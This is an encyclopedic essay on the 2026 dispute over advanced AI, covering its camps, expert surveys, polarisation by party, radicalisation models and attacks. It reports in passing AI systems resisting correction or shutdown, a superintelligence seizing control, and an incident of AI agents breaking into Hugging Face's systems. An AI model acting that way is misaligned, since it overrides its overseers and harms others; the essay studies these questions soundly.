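# Ideological Conflict over Advanced AI: Camps, Polarisation and Violence

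## The dispute over advanced AI and the steps from disagreement to violence

Researchers, companies, governments and the public disagree about whether anyone should build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or surpasses human abilities, how fast, and under whose control. For decades the dispute involved a small circle of computer scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers. It reached the United Nations in 2023, after hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By November 2026 at least one member of the US Congress wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Two attacks in the United States in April of that year had brought violence into the dispute.

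### What people disagree about

*Transformative AI* is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Two related terms describe abilities rather than effects. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks, and *superintelligence* is AI far better than the best human experts at nearly all of them. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what people want from it. Misalignment matters more as systems become more capable, because a capable enough system could stop people from correcting it or switching it off. *Extinction risk* is the probability that AI causes the death of every human. In most surveys, the term also covers permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but no longer decide their own future.

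The first point in dispute is whether AGI is coming at all. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, put this question before the better-known one of whether AGI would help or harm humanity. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect a profound change, with a mixed group of sceptics. They see the disagreement as only partly technical. People differ over whether intelligence can exist outside a living body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress keeps accelerating or flattens out, and knowing how present systems work does not settle these questions.

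By late 2026 much of the argument had moved to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a common view among AI safety researchers that within a few years AI will automate most AI research, superintelligence will follow quickly, and the world will change radically soon after. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* presents arguments on each side. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects that AI still automates only short stretches of research and that each further gain needs far more computing power and money than the last. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied internal data from the AI company Anthropic and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up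 in the company's progress. Outsiders cannot check those data.

The broadest evidence on what researchers expect comes from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed them since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. When asked about the automation of every occupation, however, they gave a date of 2098. These dates should be treated as rough, since the two questions describe nearly the same event but the answers are 56 years apart. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, and those working at the leading companies were probably underrepresented.

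The second point in dispute is whether advanced AI could kill or disempower people. AI Impacts asked survey respondents for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Answers varied widely. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, as Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Estimates also differ between groups. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a roughly tenfold gap between subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard discussion of the subject gave a median of about 50%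 before it began.

Some of this disagreement is about words. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" by named experts that run from 10% to 99.9%. It notes that the word may mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe, a wider term for any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and that estimates often give no date. Comparing two people's numbers may therefore not show whether they agree. But the warnings did become more urgent in the autumn of 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

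People who think extinction far-fetched may still fear losing their jobs or their say in public affairs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) identifies firms that depend on routine tasks, and manufacturing and logistics regions, as the most likely to suffer heavy losses of jobs and wages. It also repeats a 2019 OECD estimate, made before the current generation of AI systems, that automation could replace about 14% of jobs and substantially change another 32%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected ratings from 272 experts in late 2025, who placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe harms they expected within five years. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics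 Of Superintelligence* that talk of an inevitable superintelligence serves the companies that claim only they can make it safe.

The last dispute is over what to do. The main argument for speed is that if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, a country or company that holds back will lose that advantage to a rival. Fisher and Severini note that belief in a coming transformation creates this pressure whether or not the belief is true. Others want to "pace the frontier", slowing or pausing the most advanced work so that AI self-improvement does not run out of control. RAND, an American research institute, takes a middle position, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473* as keeping every option open and funding safety research, security and technology to verify future agreements.

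Those who want to stop advanced AI development altogether think that slowing down would leave the main problem in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that would bind all relevant companies and governments. In *Being Against Handoverism*, TheZvi argues that the laboratories have no workable plan except to let AI systems take charge, and that the only better course he knows is not to build superintelligence. He discusses Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who thinks humans could keep control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor and outpace the others, but who also doubts that the present course leads there. In an online poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems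 to slow. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop. The sample is too small to show more than that both views are common.

### Six steps

Several steps lie between a disagreement like this and violence, and a society can reach any one of them without going on to the next.

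1. *Disagreement* exists when people hold incompatible beliefs about a question, or want incompatible things done about it. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, others thought it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to judge. Nobody joins a camp by answering a newspaper's question.

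2. A *camp* is a group whose members share linked beliefs, a sense of belonging, organisations and a named opponent. A country can contain one without dividing around it. The United States has had a Prohibition Party since 1869, with conventions, candidates and an enemy in the liquor trade, and most Americans pay it no attention.

3. *Polarisation* is a change in the opinions of a wider public. Opinions may move towards opposite extremes, which is issue polarisation, or line up with party membership whether or not they become more extreme, which is partisan sorting. When New Zealanders voted in 2016 on replacing their flag, supporters of the governing National Party were much readier to change it than Labour supporters were. The old flag won, and the subject largely dropped out of politics.

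4. *Hostility* is dislike and distrust of the people on the other side, as distinct from disagreement with them. Political scientists call its growth affective polarisation. Many American Democrats and Republicans feel it towards each other, and large majorities of both still tell pollsters that political violence is wrong.

5. *Support for violence* is a survey answer approving of violence for political ends. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, cite polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain thought suicide bombing in defence of Islam sometimes or often justified. That would be about 50,000 adults in each country. The number who had taken any violent action was, by their estimate, perhaps in the hundreds.

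6. *Violence* is the deliberate use of physical force against people or property for the sake of a cause. Even this last step need not spread. In the two American attacks of April 2026 nobody died, and analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found no link between the attackers and no organisation behind them, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

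The list is ordered by seriousness, but individuals do not have to go through it step by step. McCauley and Moskalenko separate opinion from action for this reason. They describe a pyramid of opinion, with the indifferent at its base, and a pyramid of action, with the inactive at its base, and they hold that people skip levels in both. Some people turn to violence out of revenge, loneliness or loyalty to a friend, and have few political ideas. McCauley and Moskalenko claim that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. This figure is a rough comparison of tens of thousands who hold such ideas with hundreds who act, but even a considerable error would leave the first group much larger.

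Legal protest is also a poor predictor of illegal violence. Moskalenko and McCauley (2009), in *Measuring Political Mobilization*, asked students in the United States and Ukraine, and a representative sample of Americans, how ready they were for legal, peaceful action and how ready for illegal or violent action. The two kinds of readiness were correlated but distinguishable, and the results gave only mixed support to the idea of a "conveyor belt" from activism to terrorism. The study measured intentions, though, and few people admit in a questionnaire that they intend to commit a crime.

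The steps from disagreement to violence are separate, but they can influence one another. McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, call for more attention to what people believe the public thinks, since that belief can encourage or discourage violence. Expecting admiration rather than disgust could encourage a would-be attacker, even if the same few people would ever consider acting.

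### Attacks, campaigns and wars

Different kinds of violence have very different causes. An individual or small group with a motive, a weapon and an opportunity can carry out an attack even in a society where almost everyone condemns it, so explaining the attack requires looking at the attackers' own lives. McCauley and Moskalenko find that many lone attackers resemble school shooters and assassins, with a grievance, weak social ties and often depression. Others are sociable people driven to act by sympathy for victims.

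An organised campaign is a series of attacks that a group plans and sustains. It needs recruits, money, hiding places and a reason to continue after the first arrests. Donatella della Porta, a sociologist whose work McCauley and Moskalenko review, compared left-wing, right-wing, Basque nationalist and jihadist underground groups. She found that violence grew out of their interactions with police who overreacted to protest and with rival factions that tried to outdo each other. Underground cells that were cut off from their sympathisers became more extreme and cared more about avenging their own members than about the original cause.

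War is sustained fighting between organised armed forces, usually with a state's forces on at least one side. Governments and armed movements start wars, and they can send people to fight who have no strong feelings about the issue. To explain a war, we need to know why leaders who could have bargained chose to fight, and the psychology of lone attackers helps little with that. The same evidence is therefore more useful for understanding some kinds of violence than others. If 5% of a population approves of violence, a campaign may find shelter and recruits, but the figure is almost no help in predicting the next lone attack and not much more help in predicting a war.

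### Older conflicts as evidence

There have been too few cases of violence over AI to generalise from, and none has run its full course, so researchers turn to older conflicts whose outcomes they know. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, written for CSIS, McCabe (2026) judges the risk of AI-related violence partly by how earlier terrorist causes emerged. Other conflicts resemble the AI dispute in particular ways. The sides in Europe's religious wars fought partly over beliefs that neither thought it could compromise on. English machine-breakers in the early nineteenth century feared for their livelihoods. People who attacked abortion clinics believed they were preventing mass killing, and radical environmentalists destroyed property to stop what they saw as the ruin of nature.

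The main weakness of studying past movements to explain violence is that the chosen cases are often the ones that turned violent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 movements believe their opponents endanger humanity, and that 10 of them turn violent. A historian who studies only those 10 finds the belief every time and may conclude that it leads to violence, although 95% of the movements that held it stayed peaceful. To tell whether the belief made violence more likely at all, the historian also needs to check whether movements without it turned violent less than 5% of the time.

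Research on terrorism has the same problem. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a study of 117 "homegrown" jihadists that found political grievance to be their strongest common trait. The study included the caveat that many peaceful Muslims might share it. Comparisons with people who held similar views and stayed peaceful are rare. In one of them, Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists with 28 non-violent radicals. Both groups distrusted the government and hated its foreign policy. The terrorists stood out for their loathing of Western society and a shallower grasp of Islam, while the radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, attended university and held a job. A study of only the terrorists would have ranked distrust of government high among the causes.

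The movement against nuclear weapons is the obvious peaceful comparison for the dispute over AI. Its members also believed that a small number of powerful people were gambling with human survival, and the great majority never harmed anyone. The movement seldom appears in histories of political violence because it produced so little of it.

Older cases may also draw attention to the wrong people. Earlier work on anti-technology extremism, the view that technology must be destroyed and that violence is justified in doing so, looked mainly at anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. *Beyond Misuse*, from CTC at West Point, argues that the pace, ownership and reach of AI give so many people a grievance that violence could come from outside all of these groups.

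## Who the camps are and whether they are real

Writers on AI commonly sort people in the dispute into "doomers", "accelerationists" and "AI ethicists". A camp needs more than shared opinions, but the people who want a halt, the accelerationists and the critics of present harms come close to being full camps. Those who regard AI as a normal technology are closer to a school of thought. The laboratories building the most advanced systems do not fit well into any of these groups, because their leaders warn of catastrophe while competing to build the systems they warn about.

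### What each side argues

The best-known case for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares MIRI's 2025 statement, *The Problem*, with two other manifestos. MIRI argues that companies are deliberately building systems that pursue goals, because such systems are worth money. In its view, a superintelligent system whose goals differed from human ones would gather resources and control, and keeping people alive would rarely be the most efficient way to reach its goals. The system would therefore kill humanity, either deliberately or as a side effect. To prevent this, MIRI wants governments to build an international "off switch" for AI development. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt in *Time*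 in 2023, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put the case to general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started the activist group PauseAI in 2023. It lobbies politicians and holds lawful demonstrations for a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful systems until developers can show that they are safe. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. Support for some kind of halt extends well beyond these groups. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, and the Center for AI Safety, another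 non-profit, described them as a bipartisan coalition.

Accelerationists hold nearly the reverse. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 among pseudonymous writers, the best known of whom is the physicist Guillaume Verdon ("Beff Jezos"). Its name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much of the research on extinction risk. E/acc writers hold that life and markets both tend to capture and use more energy, that AI continues this process, and that central attempts to steer it will fail or do harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a more conventional version in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that only technology offers growth without limit, that free markets find the best uses for it, and that more technology can solve any material problem. He also claims that slowing AI will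 lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he calls a form of murder.

A third group rejects both pictures of the future. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 after a disputed departure from Google. DAIR wants the people a technology affects to help choose and design it, and to be paid for taking part in research. Its researchers also defend the right to refuse to build a system. They and their allies write about biased policing and hiring software, surveillance, and the poorly paid workers who label data for AI companies.

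Some of these critics regard extinction warnings as part of the problem. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) borrow the sociologist Stanley Cohen's idea of a moral panic, in which public outrage at a scapegoat far exceeds the harm it does. Panics usually come from officials and newspapers condemning a marginal group, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the heads of AI companies are spreading this one, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable. They also fault protesters for slogans against "AI", a word that covers many unrelated technologies, because such slogans make it look like one autonomous force, which helps the companies. Their marketing explanation fits executives better than others who give these warnings. MIRI sells no AI models and wants governments to ban what the industry most wants to build,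 and the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, when nobody had such a product to sell.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet. They accept that its effects will be large, but expect them to take decades, because organisations need time to find uses for a new method, change how they work and satisfy regulators. They also expect people to keep control throughout, and think governments should concentrate on making society resilient to accidents and misuse. Their view concerns how fast the economy adopts AI, so rapid adoption in regulated or dangerous work would count against it, but high scores on AI benchmarks do not refute it.

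The laboratories combine parts of several positions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published a 38-page essay in January 2026 that warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Anthropic kept releasing more capable models, a practice he and his rivals usually defend by saying that others would build the technology anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the companies' leaders increasingly agree they may need to slow down, but that any company doing so alone would risk falling behind.

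### How others have sorted them

The classification that reached the widest audience comes from *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. It divides the field by vocabulary into "doomsayers", who talk about safety and the end of humanity; "reformers", who talk about ethics and present injustice; and "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders think a struggle over who will hold power and money lies behind each vocabulary. The warriors are their most useful addition, because other schemes usually omit people who think about AI mainly as a contest between states.

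Schneier and Sanders sympathise openly with the reformers, and this affects how they define the other groups. They group people who want to stop AI with researchers who are, in their words, "proceeding full steam ahead". They give accelerationists no faction of their own, and place a call by the investor Reid Hoffman to accelerate technology among the warriors. They cite Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who doubts that existential risks will arrive suddenly, as an authority against the doomsayers, although he holds a position in the dispute too.

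Oldenburg and Papyshev use different groups. They compare existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars through one text for each, by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR respectively, looking at what the writers say about the future, society, science and human choice. They conclude that, despite their differences, all three present the future as fixed unless people adopt their remedy. One manifesto per group is a small sample, and people state their views most sharply in manifestos, so the method probably exaggerates the distance between the groups. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their work a snapshot and leave a fuller classification to others. They do not cover the laboratories or those who argue that AI is a normal technology.

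The table also includes Fisher and Severini's division between "transformationalists" and sceptics. Some placements are inferences because these writers did not sort all five positions themselves.

| Position | Schneier and Sanders | Oldenburg and Papyshev | Fisher and Severini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt advanced AI | Doomsayers | Existential risk | Transformationalists |
| Accelerate | No separate place; partly warriors | Accelerationists | Transformationalists |
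| Critics of present harms | Reformers | Critical AI | Mostly sceptics |
| AI as normal technology | No place | No place | Sceptics |
| Laboratories | Doomsayers and warriors | No place | Transformationalists |

The number of sides therefore depends on the question. MIRI, Andreessen and Amodei are on one side of whether AGI is coming, and DAIR and the Princeton authors are on the other, but Andreessen is alone on whether to slow down.

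### What experts actually disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) starts from beliefs rather than from groups, as these schemes do. The study, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews mostly on science and technology. The episodes were released between April 2018 and March 2026. The researchers used language models to reduce what each guest said about AI risk to "reasoning chains", each made up of a conclusion and the premises supporting it. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. This produced 1,943 conclusions, with about five premises each.

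Each premise is a definition, a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, or a value judgement. In 76% of cases the guest left at least one premise unspoken and the models supplied it. Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion on a subject with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and looked for contradictions between the two chains of reasoning. They singled out "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

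One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. LeCun told Fridman that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and Yampolskiy said that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether an ecosystem of well-behaved AI systems could make it possible to recover from a failure. LeCun also cites the history of countermeasures to new technologies, and they disagree about whether it applies to a disaster that leaves no second chance.

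The table gives the share of root disagreements of each type in three debates. The figure in brackets is the share expected if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it. Disagreements about definitions make up the small remainder.

| Type of premise | Extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
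| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Present facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

In the debates over extinction and jobs, speakers mostly share values and disagree about what will happen and why. Values matter more in the debate over AI companions, where people differ about whether a relationship with a machine can be real, but that debate has too few conclusions for this difference from the other debates to be statistically reliable. Optimists and pessimists on the same subject also use a similar mix of premises, which gives no support to the common idea that one side relies on evidence and the other on moral feeling.

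These findings may not generalise far. The podcast's guests are experts or close to it, and they were speaking to one friendly interviewer, so the sample probably includes few campaigners. People may also give reasons in public that are not the ones that persuaded them. Two human reviewers fully accepted 196 of the 200 argument chains they checked, but they checked only the extraction of arguments, not the later classification of disagreements. However, an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also traced their differences mainly to forecasts and models of cause and effect.

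Koçak and colleagues conclude that evidence can narrow a dispute about forecasts, but warn that the same dispute may turn into one about identity and values. The earlier project is less encouraging, because months of structured discussion produced little convergence even among people who had agreed to take part. A disagreement that is testable in principle may still last until the event it concerns has happened, and if that event is extinction, no one would be left to resolve it.

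### Linked beliefs, belonging and opponents

A camp needs its members' views on different questions to be linked, but Koçak and colleagues did not measure whether people who are optimistic about extinction risk are also optimistic about jobs. Some prominent people are optimistic about one and not the other. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told Fridman in 2023 that AI's effect on employment was no cause for concern, and in the same year he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The links are stronger among people who write manifestos. Someone who accepts Andreessen's view of markets has a reason to oppose regulation, expect new jobs and distrust warnings of disaster.

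Evidence of belonging is patchier. Accelerationists chose their own name, and many added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. Andreessen listed Verdon among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that accelerationists have fewer formal organisations than the other groups. PauseAI and Stop AI have members and meetings, and DAIR has staff and a written research philosophy. When an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed a letter on slowing AI in July 2026, he assured his "accelerationist followers" that he still stood with them against death and disease. He evidently expected them to see his signature as a kind of desertion, which suggests that a group exists.

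Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields. Any two specialities would show some separation, so these figures are evidence of distance, not hostility. There are also exceptions, such as a 2025 article that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with members of the AI Futures Project, a group that expects superintelligence soon, listing what they agreed on.

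All of the groups except the defenders of normal technology readily name opponents. Andreessen includes "existential risk" and "tech ethics" in a list of enemies, though he says the enemies are ideas, not people. MIRI accuses the laboratories of failing to treat the danger seriously. DAIR opposes both MIRI and Andreessen, arguing that they distract from harm already under way, so the conflict does not divide neatly into two sides.

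### The laboratories ask for a slower pace

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several leaders of the AI companies took up a demand that had until then come mainly from their critics. Employees of the leading companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July that Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories say that AI research may soon be largely automated, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

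The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* gives the number of signatures at launch in its title. The total passed 1,300 within days. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and, according to Fortune (2026), Meta's chief scientist and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz cites a count, made on the evening of the launch with staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind had signed. These are minimum figures for support, because employees who did not sign may have agreed with the letter or may never have seen it.

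The letter attracted so many people partly because its wording commits them to little, so a signature is weak evidence of which camp someone belongs to. Signatories ask for the ability to slow down but take no position on whether to use it, and the text avoids the words "pause" and "extinction". Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down to survive, and Viemccoy, who wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping", both signed. Soares, from MIRI, called the text soft-pedalling. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity, and that opening a sentence with "To realize AI's potential" assumes that the project is a good one in need of extra care. Mowshowitz, who writes as TheZvi and thinks the danger is grave, agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get signatures.

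Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He began with the benefits he expects, among them cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*. He then wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, because safety work was falling behind. He gave two reasons, early signs of self-improving AI and an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His plan has three steps:

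1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access that an employee would have, so that they can check its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Governments extend the coordination internationally, including to China.

Altman said that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk, whose own AI company competes with both, wrote "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, a collection of industry reactions, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were also broadly favourable. Musk's reply committed him to nothing, and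 his company was the one conspicuous absence from the July letter.

Critics who shared little beyond a suspicion of Amodei attacked the essay. David Sacks, an investor who opposes most AI regulation, said that companies afraid of superintelligence could agree not to build it, and should not demand their preferred rules in return. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel. Karpf (2026), who wants the state to regulate AI companies more aggressively, accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei believes what he writes, but argued that every proposal benefits Anthropic. He pointed out that banks have supervisors on site because governments require it, and that evaluators whom the industry pays or may later hire would not stay independent.

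The essay also divided people who fear the same catastrophe. In a second part, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he argued, the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, it should resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei and Lifland disagree about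 how long the safety problem will take to solve and whether China would cooperate. Koçak and colleagues found that most expert disputes stem from these kinds of question.

The industry also disagrees about open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Days before the July letter, several AI companies signed a statement praising them, and Willison noted that Anthropic did not. Amodei denied wanting to ban open models but warned that they could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, holds that safety depends on openness, and he has asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme. Allies on pacing thus disagree about openness, and this cross-cutting division makes it harder for either dispute to split the industry into two blocs.

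The laboratories are not a camp in the ordinary sense, because their staff do not agree on how fast to go and their most obvious opponents are each other. It is harder to judge whether the laboratories' warnings are sincere. OpenAI halted some training of its most advanced model for a little over two weeks in 2026, which was a real sacrifice, though a small one for a company that then released the model.

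### "Doomer" and "TESCREAL"

"Doomer", a name supplied by opponents, usually means a person who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone. In his essay of January 2026, Amodei used "doomerism" more widely, for the belief that doom is inevitable and also for thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He blamed a backlash against safety work on people who used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replied that the word served as a slur, letting Amodei place himself between two supposed extremes and dismiss anyone more worried than he was without answering their arguments. The first of Amodei's meanings also fits groups such as PauseAI poorly, because people who thought doom inevitable would have little reason to lobby for a treaty.

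The religious comparison has academic defenders. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares the "doomer" story with Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end of the world and finds the same sequence in both, from a corrupt present through prophecy and tribulation to salvation. He concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. The resemblance may explain why the story appeals to people, but it cannot show that the story is false. Thelot's own example of a secular version is a story in which scientists divert an approaching asteroid, and a true asteroid warning would follow the same pattern. The final stage, salvation, also fits the optimists better than MIRI, which expects no paradise after the disaster.

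"TESCREAL" is an acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope to improve or surpass the human condition through technology, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people in the far future. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it drives the race to build AGI, to the detriment of people whom AI harms today. Under this label, people who want to halt AI and people who want to accelerate it belong to the same ideological tradition, despite their disagreement.

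James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing version of transhumanism, replied in 2023 that the acronym works like a conspiracy theory, because it treats loose historical connections as a common plan and ignores the movements' socialists and egalitarians. Others object that it groups together people with opposite practical demands, and that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Gebru and Torres can fairly reply to the objection about opposite demands that movements that fight each other can still share a premise, here that superintelligence is coming and will decide humanity's future. Yudkowsky and the accelerationists did emerge from overlapping circles of people interested in the singularity. But the acronym does not describe a group that people feel they belong to. Hardly anyone calls themselves a TESCREAList, and a person who wants AI laboratories closed is unlikely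 to feel loyalty to someone who runs one.

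## How far the public and the parties are divided

Most voters belong to no camp in the dispute over AI. Whether the dispute could split a whole society depends partly on how their opinions are distributed, and national totals can hide this. Suppose a country has 100 people and two parties of 50 members each, and that 50 people want the government to regulate AI and 50 do not. The parties could divide in either of these ways:

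| | Party A, for and against | Party B, for and against | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 50 and 50 |
| Sorted | 45 and 5 | 5 and 45 | 50 and 50 |

A national poll gives the same result in both countries. The amount of disagreement is also the same, since each country has 2,500 possible pairs of a supporter and an opponent. Half of those pairs belong to the same party in the unsorted country, but only 18% do in the sorted one, where most arguments about regulation are also arguments between the parties. The move from the first case to the second is called partisan sorting, and it can happen because people change their minds or because they change parties.

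Issue polarisation instead means that opinions move further apart. If the 50 supporters mildly favour regulation, the 50 opponents mildly oppose it, and a year later both groups feel strongly, opinion has polarised, even if each party still splits 25 to 25. Pollsters often measure affective polarisation by asking respondents to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), or to say whether they would mind if their child married a member of it. Ratings of the other side could fall sharply in either country without anybody changing their mind about AI.

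### Opinion by party

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) adds the June 2026 results. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, with independents counted under the party they lean towards.

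| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Republicans | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |

The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but the parties changed places. Republicans were the more worried party by 13 points in 2023, and Democrats were by 7 points in 2026. The gap between the parties was smaller in 2026 than in 2021 or 2023, although it had begun to widen again in the other direction. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63% between 2023 and 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties did not change significantly.

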